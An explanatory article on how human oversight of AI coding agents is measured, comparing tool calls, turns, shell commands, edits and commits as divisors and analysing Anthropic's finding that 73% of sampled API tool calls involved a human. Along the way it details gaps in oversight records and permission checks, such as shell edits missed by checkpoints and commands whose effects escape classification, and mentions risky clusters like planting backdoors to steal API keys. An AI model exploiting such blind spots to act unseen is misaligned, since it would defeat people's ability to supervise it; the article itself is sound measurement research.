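# What counts as one agent action when measuring human oversight of AI agents

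## How an agent's work is recorded and how an oversight ratio is built

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read files, run programs, search the web or send messages, often for many minutes without human input. The person who set the task can still give further instructions, allow or refuse particular actions, or stop the work. Researchers and companies have begun to measure how much people use this control, nearly always as a ratio with human acts in the numerator and some count of what the agent did in the denominator. The denominator causes most of the difficulty, because an agent's work is not divided into actions of an obvious size.

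Most of the detailed logs published so far come from coding agents, which write and repair software. Three that come up repeatedly are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Each is an agent product, meaning a model and the program that gives it tools, asks the user for permission and keeps the log.

### The loop and its layers

All three products run a loop. The user types a message, and the product sends it to the model along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns either text for the user or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the product runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that this cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user,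 which returns control to the user. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before then.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. A developer asks for the failing tests in one file to be fixed. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files, the source code and the tests. Next it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. Finally it writes a sentence saying they pass. One human message led to four calls to the model and five tool calls.

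Logs record an agent's work in layers. The smallest is the tool call, a single request by the model to run a tool. A step is one call to the model together with the tool calls it produces, so the second step in Anthropic's case held two tool calls. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and handing control back. A session is one continuous record of work and usually holds several turns.

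Real work doesn't fit these layers exactly. A task episode, meaning all the work towards one goal, may take up part of a session or span several. A tool call can also start a subagent, a second agent with its own loop. Claude Code's traces place everything the subagent does beneath the call that started it, so one top-level call may have dozens of others beneath it.

Sources also define "turn" and "step" differently. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's input to the closing message. Anthropic's page uses it for one round trip between model and tools, which gives four turns where Bolin would count one. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues count every model call and every tool call as a separate step, so the same small repair would have nine steps instead of four. A figure "per turn" or "per step" means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

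### The human acts that logs contain

The ratio's numerator counts oversight events, which are recorded human acts directed at the agent: prompts, approvals, refusals, interruptions and answers to the agent's questions.

Even prompts, which look the easiest to count, need care. Anthropic states in its log reference for Claude Code that the "user prompt" event also covers turns the product starts on its own, so a count of those events can exceed the number of times a person typed anything. The problem is worse in the company's development kit, where "UserMessage" messages carry tool results back to the model as well as words the user adds mid-work. An analyst who counted these messages would record every test result and every file the agent read as input from the developer.

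Approvals and refusals arise when the product pauses to ask whether a proposed action may go ahead. Claude Code logs each decision as an accept or a reject, along with its source. The human sources are a one-time yes, a yes that saves a lasting rule, a no, and a request that the user dismissed without answering. The source may also be a settings rule or a hook, which is a script that checks tool calls before they run. Only decisions from human sources belong in the numerator. For Codex, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists five outcomes of a permission request (approved, approved with amendment, approved for the session, denied, abort), and a separate event records whether the user or the configuration made the decision. For Cowork, a more general agent product, Anthropic describes logs that distinguish between actions the user approved, actions the user rejected, and actions that started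 automatically under existing permissions.

An interruption occurs when a human stops the agent in the middle of a turn. An answer is a human's reply when the agent stops to ask a question. Claude Code asks questions through a dedicated tool, so each question is a tool call, and one question-and-answer exchange adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of a per-call ratio.

Some human conduct is hard to count in this scheme. A Claude Code user can switch permission modes with a key combination, for instance to a mode in which file edits go through without a request, and the log records the switch. Counting the switch as one more oversight event would be odd, since its main effect is to raise or lower the number of other oversight events. An oversight ratio also leaves out attention that leads to no act. A developer who reads every line as it scrolls past and objects to none of it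 produces no event to count.

### From events to a rate

The simplest measure is the oversight rate:

oversight rate = H / A

where H is the number of oversight events and A is the number of agent actions, or an amount of time. An invented session shows how much depends on A.

A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent looks through the project, changes some code, runs the test and stops. The developer sees that the repair is in the wrong place and sends one correction. The agent then revises its work and makes a commit, a saved snapshot in the project's history. The log contains 2 turns and 20 tool calls. Ten calls read or search files, four edit files, and six run shell commands (text commands to the operating system). Four of these commands run only the failing test, which the developer's settings already allow. One runs the full test suite, and one makes the commit.

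The developer receives three permission requests, for the first edit, the full test run and the commit, and approves all three. Approval of the first edit covers edits for the rest of the session, so the other three edits go ahead without a request. The session lasts 12 minutes. The agent works for 6 minutes and waits for the other 6 while the developer reads, types or decides.

Two prompts and three approvals make five human acts.

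| Unit of agent activity | Amount in the session | Human acts per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 20 | 0.25 |
| Shell command | 6 | 0.83 |
| File edit | 4 | 1.25 |
| Commit | 1 | 5 |
| Turn | 2 | 2.5 |
| Hour elapsed | 0.2 | 25 |
| Hour of agent work | 0.1 | 50 |

The developer's behaviour is the same in every row. The developer acted once for every four tool calls, which sounds like fairly loose supervision, but five times for every commit, which sounds like close supervision. The second figure is twenty times the first. The two hourly rates differ by a factor of two only because one includes the time when the agent was waiting.

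The numerator is also open to some debate. If the opening request counts as assigning the work rather than overseeing it, H is four, and every figure in the last column falls by a fifth. This change is small compared with the effect of the divisor.

### Coverage

A rate gives the amount of human activity relative to the agent's. It does not give the proportion of the agent's actions that any human touched. For that the measure is oversight coverage:

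oversight coverage = A_h / A

where A_h is the number of agent actions in which a human was involved in some way. Coverage cannot exceed 1. A rate can, as the figure of 1.25 per edit shows, because several human acts may fall on one agent action or on none in particular.

Coverage depends heavily on what "involved" means. In the invented session, the developer directly approved 3 of the 20 tool calls, so coverage is 15%. Including the three later edits, which went ahead under the permission given for the first, raises it to 30%. If a prompt counts as involvement in everything the agent does in response, coverage is 100%, since both turns began with a human message.

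The middle figure is also hard to extract from a real log. In an interactive Claude Code session, the log would list the user as the source of the first edit but label the three later ones "config". Calls allowed by the user's settings and calls the product treats as inherently safe get the same label, and the event doesn't record which reason applied. An analyst would have to infer from the earlier approvals which later calls they covered.

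Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both a rate and a coverage figure. The rate is for Claude Code, where experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. The coverage figure is for the company's public API, through which other firms' software reaches the model, and where 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. The 73% is best read as an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes found human involvement where there was none. It also does not describe the typical deployment. The researchers sampled individual tool calls, so agents that make many calls count for more than agents that make few.

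### Pooling sessions or averaging them

The same weighting question comes up whenever an analyst combines sessions into one number. Let session i have H_i oversight events and A_i agent actions, and let there be n sessions. There are two natural ways to combine them:

pooled ratio = (H_1 + … + H_n) / (A_1 + … + A_n)

average of ratios = (H_1/A_1 + … + H_n/A_n) / n

The pooled ratio is also an average of the session ratios, but it weights each session by its share of all actions, while the plain average weights every session equally. The two are equal when all sessions are the same length or when people oversee long and short sessions at the same rate. Otherwise, they can differ widely.

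Suppose the developer's session has 5 oversight acts over 20 tool calls, and a longer session has 10 over 400. Their rates are 0.25 and 0.025. Pooling the counts gives 15/420, or about 0.036. Averaging the two rates gives about 0.14, nearly four times as much.

Real sessions vary enough in length for this to matter. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,400. A pooled ratio over such data mostly describes the long sessions. Averaging has a different problem, because a ratio is undefined when its divisor is zero. At least a quarter of the turns in *TraceLab* contained no tool call, so an average of per-turn ratios would have to leave out those turns and their human prompts. Pooling keeps those prompts in the total. With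 a rarer unit such as the commit, an average of per-session ratios would have to leave out every session without a commit by the agent.

The right version depends on the question. The pooled ratio measures how much human activity there is per agent action across all the work. The average or median of the per-session ratios is a better measure of how closely a person supervises in a typical session.

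### Why no unit is simply given

One stretch of behaviour can be counted as one action or many, which complicates the choice of divisor. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, faced this problem early. Their standard model divides time into steps, and the agent chooses one action at each step. The model can treat a single movement of a robot's joint as one action, but not "travel to another city", which people also choose, weigh against alternatives and carry out.

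*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an "option" as a course of action that may last any number of steps. An option has three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of situations in which the option can start. π is the policy, which gives the probability of each possible move in each situation. β gives the probability that the option ends in each situation the agent then reaches. The paper's example is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it ends when the door is open.

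A single move also fits this definition, as an option that always ends after one step (β = 1 everywhere). Two options carried out in sequence make another option. Sutton and colleagues deliberately used one word for single moves and longer sequences so they could treat them alike, and they show that the same path through a series of situations can be analysed at either level.

A coding agent's turn has this structure. It starts when a message arrives, continues with any tools the model requests, and ends when the model replies without requesting one. A single edit and the whole repair of the failing test also have this structure. The developer's 12 minutes can accurately be described as twenty actions, two actions or one action.

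The unit of action has to depend on the purpose of the ratio, because there is no natural smallest unit to count. The options framework has a bottom layer of primitive actions, but the person who builds the model decides where to put it, and Sutton and colleagues note that even these actions could vary in length. Tool calls are no more basic. One shell command can run a script that alters a thousand files, while reading three short files may take three calls. Measuring how often a person had the chance to stop a harmful change requires counting changes, while measuring how much human effort an hour of agent work takes requires tracking time.

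## Counting every tool call

A practical advantage of tool calls over larger units is that a model provider can see them without knowing how the agent works. Whatever the agent's task, the model's requests to run tools all pass through the provider's servers. Anthropic based the broader half of its February 2026 study of agent autonomy on these requests.

### Why a provider would choose this unit

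Thousands of customers use Anthropic's models through its public API, and the company sees little of what they have built. A customer may be running a single loop or several agents that hand work to each other. The requests arrive separately, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link them into sessions. The researchers would have had to guess which requests belonged together to count sessions or task episodes, so they counted tool calls instead. This also suited their definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, since on that definition tool calls are the basic parts of an agent's behaviour.

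An alternative to counting tool calls is to inspect the agent's code. The similarly titled *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code, the program that runs the model and its tools, for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. This avoids the expense and risk of running the agent. But the assessor needs the code, and model providers generally don't have their customers' code. The code also shows only what control a person could exercise, while a record of tool calls can contain signs that someone exercised it.

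A tool call is also small enough for an analyst to label by its consequences. A session might include forty harmless file reads and one email to a customer. A single risk score for that session would either hide the email's risk in an average or treat the whole session as risky. Labeling each call lets the analyst assess the email separately from the reads.

Companies other than the model provider can have less access to data on tool calls. GitKraken, which makes tools for software developers, sells a measure of how much developers delegate to agents, based on the number of tool calls in their sessions. According to GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score*, the measure covers Claude Code and Codex but not the coding tool Cursor, whose API doesn't expose tool calls per session in a form GitKraken can score.

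### The results from Anthropic's API

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Its model Claude then classified each one in context, with access to the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions to the agent) and the conversation so far. Claude could also answer that something was impossible to infer. The main results are shares of tool calls:

| Claude's judgement from the context | Share of tool calls |
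|---|---|
| The agent has at least one kind of safeguard | 80% |
| A human is in the loop in some way | 73% |
| A human is involved, minimal-complexity tasks only | 87% |
| A human is involved, high-complexity tasks only | 67% |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |

Safeguards include restricted permissions as well as requirements for human approval, so an agent can have a safeguard without any person watching it. At 0.8%, the sample would contain about 8,000 irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

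The simplest tasks include editing a line of code, and the highly complex ones include writing a compiler and finding zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic offers two explanations for why humans are less involved in complex tasks. The first is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The second is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who in Claude Code tend to give the agent more freedom. The second explanation is a conjecture, because Anthropic can't measure how long the people behind API traffic have been using agents.

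Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. One exception was planting backdoors to steal API keys (risk 6.0, autonomy 8.0), but Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security evaluations. It considers the scores useful for comparing actions but not very meaningful as absolute values.

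With almost a million calls, random sampling error is tiny. If the draws were independent, the 95% margin of error around 73% would be about 0.09 percentage points. The serious doubts are about what Claude was classifying and whether a share of calls is the right measure for the reader's question.

### What 73% means

The 73% figure measures coverage, the share of tool calls with human involvement. It isn't an oversight rate, because it doesn't count what the humans did. Suppose 730 of 1,000 tool calls had human involvement. If a person approved each of the 730 separately, there were 0.73 human acts per call. If a person instead typed ten prompts that each set off 73 calls, there were 0.01 acts per call. Coverage is 73% in both cases if a prompt counts as involvement in the calls that follow it.

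The second pattern is plausible. In later research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that a prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a work on agents for molecular science, gives a true rate for contrast:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

Here N_gate is the number of mandatory human gates, the points at which the process requires a person to step in, and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. The denominator, N_decision, leaves out routine operations, but someone has to judge which decisions are consequential. Anthropic's measure avoids that judgement, but someone still has to decide what makes a human "involved".

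Human involvement was hard to define, mainly because many transcripts contain words from people who aren't steering the agent. An agent that moderates an online forum, for instance, would receive text from people all day without taking instructions from any of them. Anthropic discusses this problem in its notes on the classification prompt, which it published in full in an appendix.

Even when a person directs the agent, "in the loop in some way" covers very different relationships. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The 73% could include calls by an agent whose user approves every payment and calls by one whose user occasionally answers a question.

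In Anthropic's checks by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement. Its errors went mostly the other way, which makes 73% an upper bound. The size of the correction depends on how often Claude saw a human who wasn't there. Let f be the share of calls without a human that Claude labelled as having one, and suppose it never made the opposite mistake. The true coverage is then

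(0.73 − f) / (1 − f)

If f was 10%, true coverage was 70%. If f was 25%, it was 64%, and if f was 50%, it was 46%.

A second note in the study gives 80% as the upper bound on the share of calls with direct human oversight. This bound is looser than 73% because the 80% also includes agents whose only safeguard is technical.

The same error could affect the comparison between simple and complex tasks. Moderating one message is a simple task in which Claude could mistake a stranger's words for supervision. If Claude mislabelled half of the unsupervised calls on simple tasks and none on complex ones, the true figures would be 74% and 67%, and most of the gap would disappear. These error rates are hypothetical, but the comparison is reliable only if the error rates are similar in both groups.

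### Long workflows count for more

The extra weight that sampling by call gives to busy agents can greatly change the result. Suppose nine deployments make 10 calls each, all with a human involved, and a tenth makes 900 calls with nobody involved. Humans are then involved in 90% of the deployments but only 90 of the 990 calls, or about 9%. A random sample of calls would correctly estimate the 9%, but a reader who took this for the share of supervised deployments would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

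The general relation is short. Let n be the number of calls a deployment makes and c the share of them with human involvement. Then

coverage by call = average of c + Cov(n, c) / average of n

where Cov(n, c) is the covariance, which is negative when deployments with more calls tend to have less human involvement. In the example the average of c is 0.9, and the second term is about −0.81. If the long deployment were the supervised one and the nine short ones were not, the error would run the other way: 91% of calls would have a human, but only 10% of deployments.

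Anthropic acknowledges that counting every tool call gives more weight to work that takes many calls, such as software work with repeated file edits. It states that its sample reflects the volume of agent activity but not necessarily the distribution of deployments. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other listed field exceeds a few percentage points. Some of that gap may exist because coding tasks take more calls, so the share of customers or tasks that involve coding could be considerably lower.

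Counting every call is a reasonable way to measure how much of what agents do happens without a person. The 900-call deployment should dominate that measure because it makes most of the calls. Finding out how many organisations leave their agents unsupervised requires a different weighting. Anthropic could probably approximate it by weighting customers equally, since it left groups with too few customers out of its risk and autonomy results and so must be able to count customers. But one customer may run many agents, so this wouldn't separate individual deployments.

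For deployments, 73% isn't necessarily an upper bound on the share with a human involved either. If complex tasks take more calls, their lower human involvement suggests that longer workflows have less of it too. In that case, 73% would understate the share for deployments, while Claude's labelling errors would overstate it. We can't tell from the published figures which effect is larger.

### What a single call leaves out

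Anthropic's classifier had the conversation up to each call, but the researchers could not reconstruct how calls combined into longer sequences. This matters for risk as well as oversight. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that use monitoring tools to support decisions in manufacturing, for example by finding the most worn of eight cycles. Such an agent can reach a wrong decision even when every tool works correctly, by skipping an item, attaching a reading to the wrong item or misapplying the rule for combining the readings. A reviewer who looked at any one call might find nothing wrong with it.

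Some oversight also happens after the last call. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists real-time monitoring, steering, and post-hoc auditing as the three main practices of agent oversight. If an agent drafts a hundred invoices overnight and an accountant checks them in the morning, the API traffic may not show the accountant's review. Anthropic says that an agent that looks autonomous in Anthropic's data may have human review downstream.

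The 73% figure is therefore an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the context of the calls. Total involvement, including later review, could be higher. The study's hand checks can't show whether it was, because they tested Claude's labels against transcripts that are missing the same information.

Test traffic also distorts the measurement. Anthropic couldn't distinguish actions in real use from those in evaluations or red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. An automated test that nobody is watching lowers measured coverage even if the proposed trade or theft never takes place.

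To compensate, Anthropic paired the API data with data from Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish and count interruptions by turn. The API data span many kinds of agents but don't include their sessions, while the Claude Code data come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Neither source covers models from other companies, and both describe late 2025 and early 2026.

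Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying API data, so they validated Claude's labels against internal data where possible. Outsiders have had even less data to work with. Anthropic has since begun to open up its usage data. Its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such arrangements could eventually let outsiders test labels like those behind the 73%.

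### One call, one action

Counting every call equally gives the same weight to a file read, a payment and a failed attempt that the agent immediately retries. The number of calls can also differ for the same work. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* compares two designs for the same tools. In one, the agent loads an item and then queries the last item loaded. In the other, it names the item in each query. Checking eight items once each would take 16 calls with the first design and 8 with the second. If a person approved only the final decision, their involvement would be the same in both designs, but the second would have twice as many human acts per call.

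Parallel calls raise a similar problem. If a model requests five file reads at once, they count as five actions even though the model made one request. A person might have no chance to step in between the second and third reads.

Repeated calls also inflate the count. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) studies agents that issue the same call with the same arguments several times in a row or get stuck in longer loops. Such calls are hard to remove consistently before computing a ratio because detection methods define loops differently. Some repeats are also useful, as when a coding agent runs the same test before and after an edit.

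The effect of extra calls on coverage depends on the definition of involvement. If only direct approval counts, one approved edit among 3 calls gives 33% coverage, and the same edit among 30 calls gives 3%. If a prompt counts as involvement in everything that follows, coverage within the workflow stays at 100%, but the 30-call version gets ten times the weight of the 3-call version in the pooled figure. An inefficient agent can therefore make human involvement look rarer or more common. GitKraken warns of a related flaw in its own score, which ranks a session of 50 tool calls that achieved nothing above a session of 10 that delivered a feature.

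Anthropic partly answers this objection, because it also labelled the calls by risk and reversibility, and it rated most of the million calls low-risk. But the 73% figure counts every call equally, including the irreversible ones. About 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, and all of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls could have been among them without changing that figure. Human coverage of the irreversible calls alone would be a more useful number.

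Counting individual tool calls may also miss most of the steering people do. In its later research on Claude Code, Anthropic had a classifier attribute the decisions in each session to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Most tool calls carry out execution decisions. A developer who settles the whole design in one message and then approves nothing would have a very low rate of oversight per call, even though their decisions shaped the result.

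For the same reason, Anthropic doesn't treat low involvement per call as proof of poor oversight. Its researchers argue that a person needs to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and they advise against requiring approval of every action. Such a rule could raise coverage to 100% even if people had stopped reading what they approved.

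## Counting only commands, file edits or commits

Half of the 20 tool calls in the invented test-fixing session only read or searched files. Leaving them out reduces the count to 10 and doubles the oversight rate, from 0.25 to 0.5 human acts per call. A stricter analyst might also leave out the five test runs, since they check the code without altering it. That would leave four edits and one commit, and the developer's five acts would give a rate of one per call.

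### The case for leaving out reading and searching

People oversee an agent mainly to control what it changes. A developer who would stop an agent from overwriting a settings file seldom has reason to stop it from reading that file. How much an agent reads also varies for reasons unrelated to oversight. Suppose two agents make the same five changes with the same approvals, but one reads 10 files first and the other reads 40. The second agent's oversight rate per tool call is a third of the first's, although people controlled its changes just as closely.

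In general, if reads and searches make up a share r of all calls, leaving them out multiplies the rate by 1/(1 − r).

Default permission settings often make the same distinction. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic, file reads and searches need no approval, but shell commands and file changes do. Other modes may leave the decision to an automatic classifier or skip approval requests. Claude Code also lets a built-in set of read-only shell commands run without approval, including those that list folders, print files and search text. The agent program in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a similar list and by default refuses some destructive commands outright.

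With these defaults, most reads add to the denominator without giving the user anything to decide. In the invented session, the developer directly approved three calls, none of which were reads, so excluding reads raises coverage from 15% to 30%.

The narrower count leaves out reads, which someone studying privacy would need to keep in the divisor. An agent that opens a file of passwords changes nothing on the disk, but it copies the passwords into a conversation that goes to the model provider.

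### Sorting tools by what they do

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, applied a similar distinction to 177,436 publicly available agent tools. They came from 19,388 servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to software and data. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, sorted each tool by its direct impact:

- Perception tools access and read data, for example by searching the internet or querying a database.
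- Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts. They include planners, calculators and memory.
- Action tools directly modify something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending emails or steering drones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the categories based on each tool's name, description and input format, with a summary of the tool's server for context. Human validators agreed with the assigned category 81% of the time.

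| Category | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

Downloads are a weak substitute for calls, however, because a developer may install a tool and never use it, or install it once and use it thousands of times. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers, and these figures don't separate the tools on a server. The study therefore counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers nine reading tools and one writing tool, a tenth of its measured usage is action, even if agents use only the writing tool. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers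 account for 79% of downloads, so a few wrong labels could also shift the result. The rise to 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can change things, but it doesn't measure the share of agents' calls that change things.

A second difficulty is that the rule classifies tools, and one tool can both read and write. Stein told the classifier to count code execution and file operations as action, although the study elsewhere gives a file-reading tool as an example of perception. A tool that runs shell commands counts as an action tool even when the agent uses it to list the files in a folder. This matters a lot for coding agents. Zhu and colleagues found that running commands is the most common type of tool call in both Claude Code and Codex.

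### What coding agents do in real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed public data on commands, edits and commits together. The Stanford researchers collect sessions from developers who install an open-source logging program made by Entire.io and store their logs in public code repositories. The program saves each session's prompts, replies and tool calls. It also creates checkpoints, which are saved records linked to commits, and attributes each committed line to the human or the agent.

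The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts, 2 million tool calls and 54,000 checkpoints. The counts below are sums of the study's tool categories, and each pooled ratio is the number of user prompts divided by that count.

| Agent activity | Count | Share of tool calls | Prompts per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 1,996,558 | 100% | 0.11 |
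| Shell commands | 916,444 | 45.9% | 0.25 |
| File edits and file writes | 325,519 | 16.3% | 0.70 |
| Checkpoints linked to commits | about 54,000 | not a tool call | 4.2 |

Shell commands are the largest group of calls in SWE-chat. Another 23% of calls read files or search. Others start subagents, ask the user questions or search the web.

Leaving out the 23% would raise any rate per call by a factor of 1.3. But many shell commands also only read. One group of 245,291 calls consists of basic file commands, such as listing a folder or printing a file. If all of these were reads, the share to leave out would be 35% and the factor about 1.55. The group also includes commands that copy and delete files, so leaving out only its reads would give a factor between 1.3 and 1.55.

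The sample covers early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions and includes no private company code, so it is not typical of all users. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, and about 69% come from Claude Code. The mix is changing quickly. The April release had 205 repositories, and 85% of its sessions came from Claude Code.

SWE-chat provides a reason to count some actions that change nothing. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent makes a particular tool call when it is ready to start work. These calls are 0.1% of the total in SWE-chat, but they were the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. In those cases, the user redirected the agent before it had changed any code. A ratio that counted only actions that change something would include these interruptions in its numerator but leave the plans out of its denominator.

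### Shell commands

One argument for counting shell commands is that they let an agent do the widest range of things, including installing software, deleting folders, contacting other computers and publishing code. They are also easy to find in a log, since most products run them through one or two tools. The SWE-chat total includes about 209,000 commands for the GitHub website or Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, and about 32,000 others that use network programs.

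The trouble is that a command can be almost any size. Two harmless command lines from Anthropic's guide to permissions show the problem:

| Command line | Tool calls | Separate commands | Commands that might change files |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cd packages/api && ls` | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `git status && npm test` | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first line moves to a folder and lists its contents. The second shows which files have changed since the last commit and then runs the project's tests. Each line contains two commands joined by "&&", but a log of tool calls has only one entry per line.

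The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project's developers have saved under that name. Normally the script only runs tests, but it could also reformat hundreds of files. The command would look the same in both cases, so an analyst would have to open the script to see what it does.

Claude Code splits such lines into separate commands when it checks permissions. It runs the first line without requesting approval because both commands are read-only. It requests approval for the second because `npm test` is not on its read-only list, and if the user gives lasting approval, it saves a rule for `npm test` alone. One approval can create up to five rules this way. For the second line, the user makes one decision, which is one approval per tool call or half an approval per command.

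A command's name doesn't settle whether it changes anything. `cat` normally prints a file, but with a redirect symbol it can write one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that could work only through a terminal, lists `cat` among the commands for observing files. An analyst who used such a list to classify commands by name alone would count writing a file with `cat` as reading one.

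Claude Code's own rules need many exceptions for the same reason. The command `find` is on the read-only list, except when it includes an instruction to delete the files it finds. Changing to a different folder and then running Git also requires the user's permission, because Git can run scripts stored in the new folder. Any command longer than 10,000 characters requires permission too, because the product can't fully analyse it. A permission system can reasonably require permission when a command's effects are uncertain, but an analyst who used its rules to choose which commands to count in a divisor would count some harmless reads as changes.

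Checking what happened to the files is more reliable. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) sorts shell commands into reading, searching, editing, testing and miscellaneous, using both the command's name and its observed effect on the repository. This requires a record of the files as well as the commands, and many logs don't have one. The shell tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, for instance, doesn't track which files a command touched, and its instructions tell the model to run `git status` or `git diff` afterwards if it needs to know.

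### File edits

A file edit is closer to what most people mean by a change. The user can compare the text before and after the edit and accept or reject it. Counting edits also leaves out the test runs and folder listings that inflate a count of shell commands.

But one edit call can cover very different amounts of work. Suppose an agent has to rename a function that appears in 30 files. With a tool that applies a patch, meaning a list of changes in a standard format, it can do this in one call. With a tool that replaces one piece of text at a time, it needs at least 30. If the developer reviews the finished work once, there is one human act per edit in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. The resulting code is identical. Baumann and colleagues put patches, single replacements and groups of replacements in one category, so their 279,413 edits are not units of equal size. (The other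 46,106 calls in the table's edit row write whole files.)

Counting changed files or changed lines would remove this difference, but many changes are made without an edit tool. Claude Code lets users restore their files to an earlier state. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* warns that the equivalent feature in the company's development kit tracks only three editing tools, so it misses changes made through the shell, such as `echo > file.txt`. According to Anthropic, the feature in Claude Code itself also usually misses edits by subagents. This gap could be large, since the agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat.

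When a shell command redirects its output into a file, Claude Code's permission system checks that file against the user's rules for edits. The command counts as a file edit for permission purposes, but not when the user tries to undo it.

How much an edit count misses depends on the tools the agent has. In *Before the First Edit?*, Varun (2026) checked for changes by computing a digital fingerprint of every Python file before and after each action. In 76 runs with a small open model, the agent changed Python code in 15, and each time its first change went through an edit tool. This suggests that an agent with a good edit tool may use it most of the time, though the sample is small and the finding covers only first changes. The agents that Yang and colleagues studied had no edit tool, so their edit count would be zero however many files they wrote through the terminal.

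A smaller benefit of comparing fingerprints is that it excludes edit calls that leave the file unchanged, either because the tool rejects the request or because the new text matches the old. A simple count of edit calls would include them. Varun's prepared tests cover both cases.

Finally, many requests need no edits. In SWE-chat, 18.2% of prompts ask the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, the most common specific request. These prompts raise the number of human acts per edit, even though the user wasn't supervising any edits. Without them, the figure would fall from 0.70 prompts per edit to about 0.58.

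### Commits

Commits have a different advantage because they mark work someone chose to keep. An agent may try five repairs and abandon four, and the commit records only the fifth. Teams also tend to organise their reviews around commits. At the company in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), the agent runs with permission requests switched off, so the number of approvals per shell command would be close to zero. But a second developer must approve every merge request, which is a proposal to add commits to the shared code.

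The size of a commit depends largely on habit. Some developers commit every few minutes, and others once a day. The same company's code began as a single commit of about 241,000 lines, which developers had built with another agent on a different platform. The project then accumulated 1,019 commits over four months. A count of prompts per commit would divide all the prompts behind those first 241,000 lines by one.

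Developers can also squash several commits into one before adding them to the shared code. If 20 prompts led to 10 commits, there were 2 prompts per commit. Squashing those 10 commits into one raises the ratio to 20 prompts per commit, although neither the developer nor the agent did anything differently while writing the code.

It can also be hard to tell which commits an agent helped to write. Some products add a line naming the agent as co-author. In the database project, 29% of commits carry such a line, but only two of the five developers use it. Stein notes that squashing can also hide these lines. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a search of public repositories that, between December 2025 and April 2026, traced 886,122 commits to Claude Code and only 731 to Codex, a ratio of about 1,200 to 1. Stein used a wider range of clues, including configuration files,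 and attributed 3,770 MCP servers to Claude and 328 to Codex or ChatGPT, a ratio of about 11 to 1. The two samples differ, but such a large gap between the ratios probably has more to do with how the products label their work than with how much people use them.

SWE-chat avoids most of this problem because its logging program attributes the committed code line by line. But a ratio per commit doesn't reflect how much the agent did before committing. SWE-chat averages 4.2 prompts and 37 tool calls per checkpoint, and the tool calls include 17 shell commands and 6 edits or file writes. If an agent ran its tests 50 more times before committing, the ratio of prompts to commits would stay the same.

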